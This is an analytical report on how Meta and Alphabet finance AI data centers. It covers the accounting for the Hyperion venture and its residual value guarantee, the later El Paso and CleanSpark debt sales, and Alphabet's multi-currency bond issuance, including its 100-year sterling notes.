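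Under US rules, Meta must consolidate the venture if it meets two conditions. It must have the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's financial performance, and it must be obliged to bear losses, or have the right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the venture. The blog post *Mind The GAAP* (dshr, 2025) quotes an analysis by Jonathan Weil of the *Wall Street Journal*. Weil finds that Meta clearly meets the second condition, because it bears the risk of delays and overruns and has guaranteed the value of the campus, so consolidation depends on whether Meta also meets the first.

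Meta argues that decisions about finding new tenants for the campus or selling parts of it have the greatest effect, and that it does not have the power to make them. This argument has some logic, because the venture's income should hardly vary while Meta stays, since its rent is largely settled and it pays for most overruns. The campus's value without Meta is far less certain.

There is also a strong case that Meta should consolidate the venture. Blue Owl controls the board, but Meta manages the construction and the property. Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting* reproduces part of a later *Journal* report, which argues that the venture's success will depend on Meta's decisions because Meta knows how to run AI data centers, while Blue Owl is a financier. A critic could add that the venture's most important decision is whether to renew the leases, which is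 Meta's alone. Meta's guarantee further weakens its case against consolidation, because Meta pays for much of the loss if the campus loses value, even though Blue Owl decides what to do with the property. However, Meta has to consolidate only if it has both power over the venture and financial exposure to it, and the contracts give Blue Owl the power over a sale.

Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), accepted this reasoning and approved the accounts without reservation. It also listed the decision as a critical audit matter, a label US auditors must attach to the hardest judgments they reviewed, and wrote that checking Meta's conclusion was "especially challenging". Auditors seldom attach the label to a single well-known deal at a large client, according to the *Journal*. *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in the capital-markets magazine IFR, takes the label to mean that the decision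 was a close call, and warns other companies that a different auditor might decide a similar case the other way.

Beignet, not the venture, owes the $27.3 billion in bonds, so consolidating the venture would not by itself have put them on Meta's books, although much of the criticism assumes it would have. If Meta consolidated the venture, its balance sheet would show the entire campus as an asset and the Blue Owl funds' 80% as a claim belonging to outside owners. The bonds would appear as Meta's own debt only if it consolidated Beignet as well.

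### How much of the rent and the guarantee Meta records

Meta cannot use the buildings until 2029, so for now its rent for Hyperion appears only in the notes to its accounts, along with its other leases that have not yet started, which totaled $182.9 billion at the end of March 2026.

In 2029, Meta must record the present value of the rent for the first four years and for any renewal it is "reasonably certain" to make. Suppose all the buildings open at once, the rent is $3.08 billion a year and the discount rate is 5%. The present value would be about $10.9 billion for four years of rent and about $38 billion for 20 years. Because Meta can leave in 2033, it can keep about $27 billion of future rent out of its liabilities, even if it is quite likely to stay.

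The short term also helps Meta classify the contract as an operating lease, which accountants treat as ordinary rent. Weil explains that under a finance lease, Meta's accounts would look more as if it owned the campus and had borrowed to pay for it.

Meta has to add the guarantee to its lease liability only if it will probably have to pay. Meta judges that a payment is not probable, so it records nothing. If Meta had a 30% chance of owing $10 billion, the expected cost would be $3 billion, but it would still record no liability for the guarantee.

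The notes to Meta's accounts give a much larger figure, a maximum possible loss on the venture of $45.99 billion at the end of March 2026. That includes the $2.37 billion investment, $12.31 billion of rent and about $28 billion for the guarantee, which leaves about $3.3 billion for construction money that Meta has yet to contribute. This is an extreme case, not a forecast, because the guarantee would cost $28 billion only if the campus became worthless. The figure excludes rent for any lease renewal.

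Meta can be clearly at risk, as IFR points out, and still keep the debt off its balance sheet, because none of these accounting tests depends on the size of the largest possible loss. Accountants look at who has power over the venture, whether a renewal is reasonably certain and whether a payment is probable.

### What Meta would pay if it left

In a simple residual value guarantee, the tenant pays the shortfall between a guaranteed value *G* and the value *V* of the property when the tenant leaves, up to a cap *C*:

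Payment = min(*C*, max(0, *G* − *V*))

If the guaranteed value is $24 billion and the property is worth $15 billion, the shortfall is $9 billion. The tenant pays only up to the $7 billion cap, which leaves the investors $2 billion short.

Hyperion's investors have better protection than that. Meta described the payment as capped when it announced the deal, but its later accounts show that the cap is the whole shortfall. The guaranteed value, which Meta calls the threshold, starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and declines over time. With *T* as the threshold at the date when Meta leaves, the maximum payment is:

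Payment = max(0, *T* − *V*)

The opening threshold is slightly more than both the $27 billion the venture expects to spend on the campus and the $27.3 billion Beignet borrowed. Meta has not published the yearly figures, but if the threshold falls roughly in line with the debt, it might be near $24 billion in 2033. The table uses that figure to compare the guarantee with what would happen if Meta owned the whole campus, owed $24 billion on it and sold it. The comparison ignores Meta's 20% stake in the venture.

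| Value of the campus when Meta leaves | Meta's payment under the guarantee | Meta's result if it owned the campus and owed $24 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | nothing | gains $6 billion |
| $24 billion | nothing | breaks even |
| $15 billion | $9 billion | loses $9 billion |
| $5 billion | $19 billion | loses $19 billion |

Meta loses as much as an owner would if the campus is worth less than the threshold. If it is worth more, an owner would keep the whole gain, whereas Meta leaves most of it to the Blue Owl funds.

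Meta sets a separate threshold for each property on the campus, so a gain on one building may not reduce what it owes on another. If Meta left two buildings with thresholds of $5 billion each, one worth $7 billion and the other $3 billion, it would owe $2 billion on the second, even though the two together were worth the $10 billion it had guaranteed.

Investors still bear some risk. Meta's payment depends on a property's fair value, which is an estimate of what it would fetch in an orderly sale. If valuers estimate $15 billion but the best offer is $12 billion, Meta pays only $9 billion and the venture is $3 billion short. Meta also owes the payment only if "certain other conditions" are met, which its accounts do not list.

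The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years, although the leases can run for 20. The four-year gap may matter less than it seems, because Meta's last chance to leave comes at the end of year 16. If the guarantee covers that date, lenders will either receive a payment then or have Meta's firm commitment to rent for the last four years. Beignet should have repaid about two-thirds of the bonds by that date.

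### Whose debt is it?

Critics say Meta has effectively borrowed the money itself. According to Weil, accepting Meta's accounts means believing that Meta lacks power over the most important decisions, that there is reasonable doubt it will stay beyond four years, and that it will probably never have to pay on its guarantee. But if Meta might leave, Weil argues, it is more likely to have to pay.

These beliefs can all be true together. "Reasonably certain" is a demanding standard, so if Meta had an 80% chance of renewing in 2033, it could fairly leave the later rent out of its liabilities. Meta would owe money on the guarantee only if it left and the campus was worth less than the threshold. With a 20% chance of leaving and a 75% chance that the campus would then be worth less than the threshold, the chance of a payment in 2033 would be 15%, which is too low to count as probable.

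Meta's views on control and on the guarantee are harder to reconcile. Meta says that remarketing the campus affects the venture's results more than anything else, and remarketing matters mainly if Meta leaves. It also says that leaving will probably cost it nothing under the guarantee. Meta can hold both views, because an unlikely event can still make the biggest difference to an investment. But its case requires a departure to be important enough to decide who controls the venture, yet so unlikely to be costly that Meta doesn't have to record the cost.

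dshr goes further than Weil and considers it certain that Meta will leave before 2041, mostly because chips make up about 60% of the cost of a new AI data center and soon become obsolete. That argument does not fit Hyperion, because the $27 billion is for buildings and long-lived equipment. Meta can replace its chips and stay. dshr makes a better point about the buildings themselves. Nvidia's cabinets of AI chips used about 140 kilowatts each in late 2025, and the company planned 600-kilowatt models for 2027, which existing data centers cannot power or cool. Hyperion may need costly changes to house later generations of chips. If so, it would be worth less to any other tenant, and Meta's payment on leaving would be larger.

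Meta defends the arrangement by pointing to its flexibility. The company cannot know how much computing it will need in the 2030s, and the leases let it reconsider every four years. Meta's announcement described the guarantee as a cost-efficient way to balance that freedom. The lenders knew the terms and received a higher yield than Meta's own bonds paid.

The value of Meta's right to leave depends on why it wants to go. If Meta finds a better site or needs a different kind of building while other companies still compete for space, Hyperion should keep its value and Meta can leave at little or no cost. An owner with a mortgage would have to find the buyer itself. If Meta wants to leave because demand for AI computing has collapsed, other tenants will probably want less space too, so the campus will be worth much less and Meta will owe billions under the guarantee. The right to leave would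 then save Meta little compared with having borrowed the money itself.

The higher yield is also a weak counterargument. Lenders did get extra yield at first, but after the notes' price jumped to 110 cents on the dollar, later buyers earned almost none of it. By then, investors seem to have concluded that Meta bore most of the risk.

They may have been too confident about the rest. Les Barclays, another writer whom dshr quotes, points out that structures like this have not been tested in a crisis. If a tenant such as Meta went bankrupt, a court might treat the lease as a secured loan or merge the vehicle with the tenant, and the bondholders' claim could then be worth less than they had thought. Meta's finances are strong, so this is unlikely. For a slump that hurts Meta without bankrupting it, the critics have the stronger argument about the deal's substance, even though Meta's accounting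 may comply with every rule.

### What the rating agencies and officials have said

Rating agencies do not have to follow Meta's accounting. S&P's A+ rating for Beignet depends heavily on Meta's promises, so if S&P cut Meta's rating, it would probably cut Beignet's too. Moody's did not rate the bonds. IFR reports that in February 2026 Moody's published an opinion that mentioned the deal and criticized "limitations" in what hyperscalers disclose about such commitments. Once a lease begins, Moody's adds it to its own measure of the company's debt.

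In a January 2026 letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, senators argued that the Hyperion structure conceals Meta's true financial condition and lets it borrow more than it otherwise could (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They pointed to the bond sale of up to $30 billion that Meta announced days after it announced the venture on October 21, 2025. Buyers of those bonds could already read about the venture, but Meta's announcement of it did not give the size of the guarantee. The senators asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of US regulators that Bessent chairs, to investigate AI debt and compel companies to supply data.

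AI Now Institute's *Require Full-Deal Transparency* calls on the federal government to stop public companies from using such vehicles to hide data center investments, or at least to investigate the terms fully. The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), an opinion piece by Sa-Pyung Sean Shin, opens with Hyperion and compares the practice to the hidden risks behind the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits the way the debt is held better than it fits the borrower, because Meta has a very profitable business to back its promises, while many homebuyers in 2008 had no comparable means of repaying their loans.

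The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, has moved more cautiously. It began researching data center investments and private credit in April 2026. Its staff will gather information to help the board decide whether to consider changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Accounting Board Researches Private Credit, Data Investments* (2026). Deloitte's *FASB Posts Highlights of IAC’s May 28 Meeting* (2026) reports that the board's investor committee discussed data center financing in May.

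Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said the same month that its staff were receiving many questions about data center deals. She advised companies to disclose clearly how all the parts of a transaction fit together, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026). By then Meta had disclosed the guarantee's opening threshold and the maximum loss in its accounts, but the accounts would be more useful to investors if Meta also listed the threshold for each year and the conditions for a payment.

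Meta used the same pattern for a later data center in El Paso, Texas, built with BlackRock. Meta planned four-year leases and a guarantee with a threshold of about $13 billion.

A records request may eventually show what the SEC thought of the first deal. On July 30, 2026, the securities lawyer William Edick asked the agency for its correspondence with Meta about the Blue Owl venture, including any advance approval of the accounting. The request was still pending when Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta* reported on it. The request alleges no wrongdoing. It also does not appear on the SEC's list of requests that involve law-enforcement records, which is weak evidence that the agency had no investigation under way.

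## Two later Meta data centers, in El Paso and with CleanSpark

In July 2026, nine months after the Hyperion sale, Meta used almost the same arrangement for a campus in El Paso, Texas, but lenders charged more. In September the developer CleanSpark, a much weaker company than Meta, borrowed $2.276 billion to build a data center in Georgia for Meta to rent, and lenders charged it even more.

### The El Paso deal

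In early May, Meta was arranging a financing package of roughly $13 billion, most of it debt, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan for New Data Center Deal* (2026). On July 27, a special purpose vehicle named Sopaipilla Investor sold $12.55 billion of notes at a yield of about 7.5%, according to 李's *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*. Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026) reports that the notes mature in November 2048 and repay principal in stages.

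Meta (2026) announced the day after the sale that funds managed by BlackRock own 80% of the joint venture through Sopaipilla and that Meta owns 20%. The funds' share of the $14 billion development cost is $11.2 billion, so Sopaipilla borrowed about $1.35 billion more than that. Interest on the notes is about $940 million a year, and the campus will not begin to open until 2028. The extra borrowing would therefore cover less than a year and a half of interest, and the funds probably have to supply the rest.

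| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of 80% | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
| Development cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| Capacity | about 2 gigawatts | about 1 gigawatt |
| Notes sold | $27.3 billion, due 2049 | $12.55 billion, due 2048 |
| Yield at sale | 6.58% | about 7.5% |
| Spread at sale | 225 basis points | 275 basis points |
| Cash Meta took out | $3 billion | $1 billion |
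| Guarantee threshold at the start | $28 billion | $13 billion |
| Start of Meta's leases or first capacity | 2029 | 2028 |

As in the Hyperion deal, the leases run four years and are renewable, the guarantee lasts 16 years, and Meta manages the construction and the property. Meta again pays any costs above 105% of the budget, so here the venture bears roughly the first $700 million of an overrun. S&P analyst Viviane Gosselin called the deal almost a copy of the previous one, according to 赵's *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升*.

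S&P gave the notes a preliminary rating of A+, the same rating it gave Hyperion's notes, and Fitch expected to rate them AA-, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*. Fitch's expected rating is the same as S&P's rating of Meta itself.

Lenders bear some risks that holders of Meta's own bonds avoid. 赵 reports that the notes are secured, but not by a direct pledge of physical assets. The collateral may be Sopaipilla's stake in the venture rather than the buildings, which would give lenders a less direct claim on the property in a default. S&P also noted that Meta can end the lease without a penalty if a severe accident delays the project by more than 18 months. Such an accident is unlikely, but if Meta then ended the lease, lenders would lose the rent that supports the entire loan.

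### What the extra 50 basis points mean

Hyperion's existing notes traded at a spread about 50 basis points narrower than El Paso's on the day of the sale. On $12.55 billion, that difference adds $62.75 million of interest a year, an amount that falls as Sopaipilla repays principal. If Sopaipilla pays only interest until late 2028 and then makes level payments for 20 years, the extra interest would total about $950 million. Meta probably pays most of this through its rent.

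The final spread on the new notes is uncertain. 金融界's *贝莱德发售123亿美元高评级债券 用于Meta得州数据中心* (2026) gives the banks' first price guidance as about 287.5 basis points over ten-year US government bonds. 金融界's *140亿美元落地得州数据中心园区！Meta(META.US)拉上资管巨头贝莱德(BLK.US)，再掀AI基建军备赛* (2026) reports the same figure for the final spread, while 李 puts it at 275. That difference is about $16 million a year in interest. The banks therefore cut the spread by at most about 12.5 basis points, much less than the 37 they later cut from the spread on Meta's euro bonds.

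A general rise in interest rates explains part of the increase in yield since October 2025, but none of the gap between the two sets of notes on the same day. El Paso's yield was about 0.92 percentage points above Hyperion's original 6.58%. About 0.5 points of that came from lenders wanting more for the risk, as El Paso's spread was 275 basis points and Hyperion's was 225. The other 0.42 points came from higher government yields, if both spreads use similar benchmarks.

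Hyperion's notes were therefore trading at roughly the same spread in July as when Beignet first sold them. Their price had fallen to about 96 cents on the dollar, according to 赵. That price corresponds to a yield of about 7% if Beignet repays in level installments from 2029. The notes had reached 110 cents soon after the October sale, and most of the fall since then came from investors demanding a wider spread. Investors still required a lower return to hold Hyperion's debt than to buy El Paso's.

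A large supply of similar bonds is the best explanation for that remaining gap. AI companies had issued $270 billion of debt by early July, close to twice the total for all of 2025, according to Bank of America figures that 李 cites. Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising* (2026) also links El Paso's higher rate to the amount of new debt. Funds that limit their exposure to one company may already have held a lot of Meta-backed debt. Investors ordered about $20 billion of the El Paso notes, 1.6 times the amount on sale, compared with around four times for Meta's own bonds. The notes rose in price when trading began, so the yield was perhaps a little higher than it had to be.

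Construction risk is a weaker explanation because neither El Paso nor Hyperion was finished. El Paso should open a year earlier than Hyperion, and Meta pays for large overruns at both sites. Construction risk helps explain why both vehicles pay higher interest than Meta does on its own bonds, but it gives lenders little reason to prefer Hyperion.

Doubts about AI demand should also have affected both campuses, since they have the same tenant and the same kind of guarantee. Such doubts may have contributed to the fall in Hyperion's price. AI stocks sold off heavily in the week before the El Paso sale, and Alphabet's spending plans had pushed down the prices of Microsoft's and Amazon's bonds. Prices alone cannot show how much of the wider spread came from fear of weak AI demand and how much from an oversupply of AI bonds.

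Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) offers another explanation, that lenders had begun to judge these projects more on their own economics and less on Meta's credit. Spreads on Meta's own bonds support this only modestly. Hyperion's spread was 127 basis points wider than that of Meta's 30-year notes in October 2025, and El Paso's was about 145 basis points wider than that of the 30-year notes Meta sold in April 2026. The gap grew by less than 20 basis points, while the spread on Meta's own notes grew by about 32. The comparison is rough, because the El Paso debt was sold in July, three months after Meta's notes, but it suggests that lenders had become warier of Meta-backed debt in general.

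Capacity also contrasts 25-year bonds with AI chips that last three to five years, but at El Paso, as at Hyperion, the venture's money does not pay for the chips.

### CleanSpark borrows against Meta's rent

CleanSpark is a bitcoin miner that now develops data centers. In July 2026 it signed a 20-year lease for a site in Sandersville, Georgia, with a highly rated technology company that it did not name. Later reports on the financing identified the tenant as Meta. The lease covers 175 megawatts of computing capacity, which CleanSpark is due to start delivering in the last quarter of 2027, and should bring in about $6.6 billion over that term, according to *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement*, a note by CleanSpark's law firm, Davis Polk.

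The lease is "triple-net", so Meta pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as the rent. The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease* (2026), published before the tenant's name was known, reported that the total could reach $11.6 billion if the tenant uses both of its five-year extensions. It also reported that the tenant has exclusive rights over CleanSpark's 885-megawatt portfolio in Texas.

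On September 18 CleanSpark (2026) announced that a wholly owned subsidiary had priced $2.276 billion of senior secured notes. The five-year notes sold at 98.5 cents on the dollar and yielded 8.25%, according to 东方财富网's *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026), which calls them the first high-yield, or junk, bond tied to Meta. Six weeks later, Meta's own five-year dollar notes carried a coupon of 5.85%. On $2.276 billion, the difference of 2.4 percentage points comes to about $55 million a year.

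Investors ordered about $10 billion of the notes, more than four times the amount on offer. But The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that CleanSpark had to make big concessions to obtain the money. As with Meta's euro bonds, the orders show demand only at the generous yield offered.

The notes' main protections are their collateral and the 20-year lease, but CleanSpark had also reduced some of the construction risk before it borrowed. In August CleanSpark (2026) reported that it had fully funded the part of the project it expected to pay for with equity, and had ordered and paid for all the equipment with long delivery times. Lenders therefore did not have to rely on CleanSpark selling more shares, or on suppliers finding scarce equipment at the last minute.

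### Why Meta's lease does not make CleanSpark's debt as safe as Meta's

Meta owes CleanSpark rent only once the data center is working, and it is not responsible for the $2.276 billion CleanSpark owes its lenders. CleanSpark sold the five-year notes at 98.5 cents on the dollar to yield 8.25%, which implies a coupon of about 7.9%, or roughly $179 million of interest a year. If construction runs late, CleanSpark must keep paying that interest from its own or borrowed money until the rent starts.

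Fitch had already treated this as a serious risk at another former bitcoin miner. In November 2025 it rated Cipher Mining's $1.4 billion of notes BB-, three steps below investment grade, because of "elevated completion risk". Cipher had signed deals with Amazon Web Services and the AI cloud company Fluidstack, according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025), but Fitch was mainly concerned about Cipher's tight construction schedule.

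After the building opens, CleanSpark's debt should be much safer. If the rent is level, it comes to $330 million a year, nearly twice the interest. But the lease runs for 20 years and the notes for only five, so CleanSpark cannot repay them from rent alone. When the notes come due in September 2031, it will have collected less than four years of rent. Even if it put all the rent left after interest toward principal, it would still owe about $1.7 billion and would have to find new lenders.

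With 16 years of Meta's rent left, CleanSpark should be able to refinance a finished building, though possibly at a higher rate. Refinancing an unfinished building would be much harder. El Paso's lenders face less of this risk because Sopaipilla repays its notes over the life of the leases and Meta has promised to pay for large overruns.

Lenders provided about $13 million per megawatt at both sites, if the two capacities are comparable. CleanSpark's higher yield therefore does not seem to come from borrowing more per megawatt. Lenders appear to have charged more because CleanSpark is the weaker developer and because of when it borrowed.

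### How lenders' terms changed during 2026

Four high-yield sales show that terms for developers improved before they got worse.

| Sale | Amount | Tenant | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, November 2025 | $1.4 billion | Amazon and Fluidstack | 7.125% |
| Cipher, June 2026 | $810 million | Amazon | 6.25% |
| Applied Digital, June 2026 | $1.59 billion | CoreWeave | 7% |
| CleanSpark, September 2026 | $2.276 billion | Meta | 8.25% |

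The June figures for Cipher come from Stanciuc (2026), *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*, who reports that Amazon had leased the West Texas site for 15 years. Applied Digital builds data centers for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. Applied Digital had paid 10% to borrow as recently as November 2025, according to Stan (2026), *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*.

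Three months after Applied Digital's sale, CleanSpark paid a rate 1.25 percentage points higher, even though its tenant, Meta, is far stronger than Applied Digital's tenant, CoreWeave. The projects differ in size and stage, so the table cannot isolate the effect of timing, but it shows that a stronger tenant was not enough to secure a lower rate.

By late November lenders also wanted borrowers in such deals to repay principal faster, according to Brill, the Invesco manager. For example, a vehicle that borrows $1 billion at 7.5% and repays it in level yearly installments over 20 years still owes $897 million after four years, when a tenant like Meta can first leave. If it repays the loan over 12 years instead, the yearly payment rises from $98 million to $129 million, but the balance after four years falls to $757 million, so the lenders depend less on what an empty data center would be worth.

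Brill also reports a preference for finished projects over unfinished ones, and for stronger lease protections and more collateral. Finished buildings remove the risk that rent never starts, and stronger lease protections give the tenant fewer ways to leave or pay less.

The El Paso and Sandersville projects, financed earlier in the year, would meet only some of these demands. Sopaipilla repays principal over time, but its campus is unfinished and its noteholders have no direct claim on the buildings. CleanSpark offered collateral and a long lease, but its building was also unfinished. Developers that cannot offer what lenders now want may have to pay higher yields, put in more of their own money or wait until a building is complete. Waiting is difficult for a small developer because it needs the loan to pay for construction.

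### Meta's next deals

李 reports that Meta executives have told bankers and fund managers the company may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars for AI infrastructure. In July, Meta was discussing further financing with the investment firm Blackstone and others. Bankers were telling clients not to expect a large fall in borrowing costs soon. For every $100 billion that Meta's partners raise, an interest rate half a percentage point higher would add $500 million a year in interest.

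In a simpler arrangement, Meta has agreed to lease a large data center under development in Shippingport, Pennsylvania, from Aligned Data Centers, which BlackRock bought in a $40 billion deal, according to Quartz (2026). BlackRock's funds therefore lend to Hyperion, own the El Paso data center and back another of Meta's landlords. Choosing more partners would spread Meta's financing more widely, but Blackstone and BlackRock may still sell the resulting bonds to many of the same insurers and funds.

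The figures do not support Capacity's claim that Meta routes most of its AI infrastructure spending through special purpose vehicles. Hyperion's original venture and El Paso will together cost about $41 billion over several years, less than a third of what Meta planned to spend in 2026 alone. In July Meta also announced that it would expand Hyperion to 5 gigawatts, at a cost of more than $50 billion, and Quartz reports that Meta will own the expansion by itself.

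## Alphabet's bonds in many currencies and its guarantees of other companies' rent

Alphabet sold bonds in nine currencies in 2026, compared with Meta's two, and some of its sterling notes are due in 2126. Alphabet also uses its credit rating to support other companies by promising to pay their data center rent if they cannot. At the end of June 2026, those promises covered up to $43.8 billion of payments.

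Moody's rates Alphabet's notes Aa2, one step below S&P's AA+, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). The company's long-term debt rose from $49.1 billion to $101.1 billion in the first half of the year. It still held $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities, according to its second-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026).

### The 2026 bond sales

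| Date | Amount | Approximate value in US dollars | Longest notes or other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $20 billion | $20 billion | due 2066 at 5.750% |
| February | £5.5 billion | $7.3 billion | due 2126 at 6.125% |
| February | CHF 3.055 billion | $3.8 billion | due 2051; coupons up to 1.87% |
| May | €9 billion | $10.2 billion | due 2063 at 4.800% |
| May | C$8.5 billion | $6.0 billion | due 2056 at 5.000% |
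| April to June | ¥576.5 billion | $3.6 billion | due 2066; coupons up to 4.60% |
| August | $25 billion | $25 billion | includes $4.5 billion due 2056 at 6.375% |
| August | A$5.5 billion | $4.0 billion | closed August 27 |
| November 2 | €6 billion | $6.6 billion | seven parts |
| November 12 | HK$8 billion (planned minimum) | $1.0 billion | due 2036, yielding 5.20% |
| November 12 | S$1.5 billion (planned minimum) | $1.2 billion | due 2056, yielding 3.80% |
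| November 19 | C$6 billion | $4.2 billion | four parts |

The figures up to June come mainly from Alphabet's report. The August figures come from *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) and *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026), two notices by Alphabet's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb. Kitson's *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (2026) describes the November euro sale. For the two Asian sales, AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026) gives the planned sizes, and EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026) gives the final yields.

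Alphabet's two US dollar bond sales of 2026 both took place before November. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) lists Alphabet among four companies that borrowed $50 billion and €15 billion between October 29 and November 5, but Microsoft, Oracle and Meta borrowed all of the dollars. Alphabet's most recent November sale of dollar bonds was in 2025, for $17.5 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026).

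Brill, the Invesco manager, puts Alphabet's borrowing for the year at $45 billion in U.S. dollars and about $35 billion in foreign currencies. That tally appeared on November 30, but it matches Alphabet's own totals for January to September, which EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026) gives as $45 billion and $35.8 billion. It therefore includes every sale in the table from February to August and none of the four in November. If the Hong Kong and Singapore sales reached their planned minimums, those four add about $13 billion and bring Alphabet's bond sales for the year to about $94 billion, slightly more than half of it in foreign currencies.

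Borrowing became more expensive for Alphabet during the year, as it did for Meta. Alphabet's dollar notes due in 2036 carried a coupon of 4.8% in February, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026), and 5.45% in August. In euros, it paid 4.1% in May on notes due in 2039, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026), and almost 4.9% in November. Part of these increases came from the general rise in interest rates.

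Spreads show more directly what lenders charge for Alphabet's own risk. Ehsan's comparison with Meta implies that Alphabet's November euro notes paid about 90 basis points over the mid-swap rate at six years and 185 at eighteen. In May, Alphabet had also paid wider spreads than in November 2025, and an average new-issue concession of 8.8 basis points, up from 7.8, according to Treasury & Risk's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for latest AI megabond deal* (2026). A new-issue concession is the extra yield a new bond offers over the borrower's existing bonds. On €9 billion, 8.8 basis points is about €8 million a year, a small price for selling that much debt at once. Horn, of the fund manager Muzinich, attributed the extra yield to worries about how the market would absorb so many bonds, not necessarily to weaker credit.

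### The notes due in 2126

The February sterling sale included £1 billion of 100-year notes, the first by a technology company since the dot-com era, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026). The notes run for far longer than Google has existed, since it was founded in 1998. Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026) reports that Alphabet was set to pay 1.2 percentage points more than the UK government. It adds that the average American pays a wider margin over government bonds on a 30-year mortgage.

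Alphabet's ability to repay the £1 billion in 2126 has little effect on what the notes are worth today. At a yield of 6.125%, that repayment has a present value of £1 billion / 1.06125^100, or about £2.6 million. The rest of the notes' value comes from interest, and the first 40 years of interest make up 91% of the total. A buyer therefore relies mainly on Alphabet's ability to pay about £61 million a year for the next few decades. For the same reason, the notes' price is only slightly more sensitive to interest rates than that of a 40-year note.

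The notes give Alphabet almost permanent funding. It will pay about £6.1 billion of interest over the century, but no one now running the company will have to refinance the £1 billion. The notes made up only a little over 1% of the year's bond sales, so they are better evidence of what some investors were willing to buy than of how Alphabet pays for data centers.

### Why Alphabet borrows outside the United States

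By the summer of 2026, the market for technology companies' dollar bonds was crowded. *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July traders were selling older bonds from Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle to make room for new ones. Dina thought buyers were running out of space in their portfolios rather than losing confidence. Alphabet can support the price of its dollar bonds by selling some of its debt in other currencies, which reduces the supply of dollar bonds.

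Selling bonds in other currencies also lets Alphabet reach investors who would buy few or no U.S. dollar bonds. A Canadian pension fund, for example, owes its members Canadian dollars, so it prefers income in that currency. Alphabet's C$8.5 billion sale in May was the largest corporate bond offering in Canadian history, according to Canadian Lawyer (2026), and its sterling and Swiss franc sales were also records for companies in those markets.

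Smaller markets can quickly run out of buyers, however. Early orders for the Hong Kong dollar notes passed HK$24 billion, three times the planned minimum, but HK$12.78 billion of that came from the banks arranging the sale, AsiaOne reports. Other investors had ordered only about 1.4 times the minimum in Hong Kong and 1.1 times in Singapore. Demand was still strong enough for Alphabet to cut its initial yield guidance by 20 to 30 basis points, but neither market looks able to absorb a sale as large as those in US dollars or euros.

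Some foreign currencies also have lower interest rates. Alphabet's Swiss franc notes carry an average coupon of 1.06% and its yen notes 2.65%, compared with 4.80% on the dollar notes it sold in February. The notes' terms differ, but that can't explain such a large gap between the franc and dollar coupons. In sterling, however, Alphabet pays more. Its sterling notes due in 2029 pay 4.125%, while the dollar notes it sold that month with the same due year pay 3.7%. Since it did not get a lower coupon in sterling, it must have gone to that market to reach the investors there.

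### How a currency swap removes most of the saving

A company that borrows euros to pay for chips or buildings in the United States has to exchange them for dollars. It can accept the risk that the euro will rise before it repays the debt, or it can fix the cost in dollars with a currency swap, a contract to exchange payments in one currency for payments in another.

Suppose Alphabet could sell ten-year notes at 5.5% in dollars or 4.0% in euros, and that €1 billion is worth $1.1 billion. Euro notes seem to save 1.5 percentage points, or $16.5 million a year. Alphabet sells the euro notes and arranges a swap with a bank:

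1. Alphabet gives the bank €1 billion and receives $1.1 billion.
2. Each year the bank pays Alphabet €40 million, which Alphabet passes on to its noteholders. Alphabet pays the bank 5.4% of $1.1 billion, or $59.4 million.
3. After ten years Alphabet returns the $1.1 billion, and the bank returns the €1 billion. Alphabet repays its noteholders, whatever the exchange rate is by then.

Alphabet's true cost is 5.4%, so it saves only 0.1 points, or $1.1 million a year. The bank charges more than 4.0% because it has exchanged dollars, on which it could earn a safe 4.3%, for euros, on which it could earn only 3.0%. It passes that 1.3-point difference on to Alphabet and adds 0.1 points for its costs. Alphabet still saves because European investors accepted a spread of 1.0 points, while American investors wanted 1.2. The saving can disappear, as it did for Meta's euro notes.

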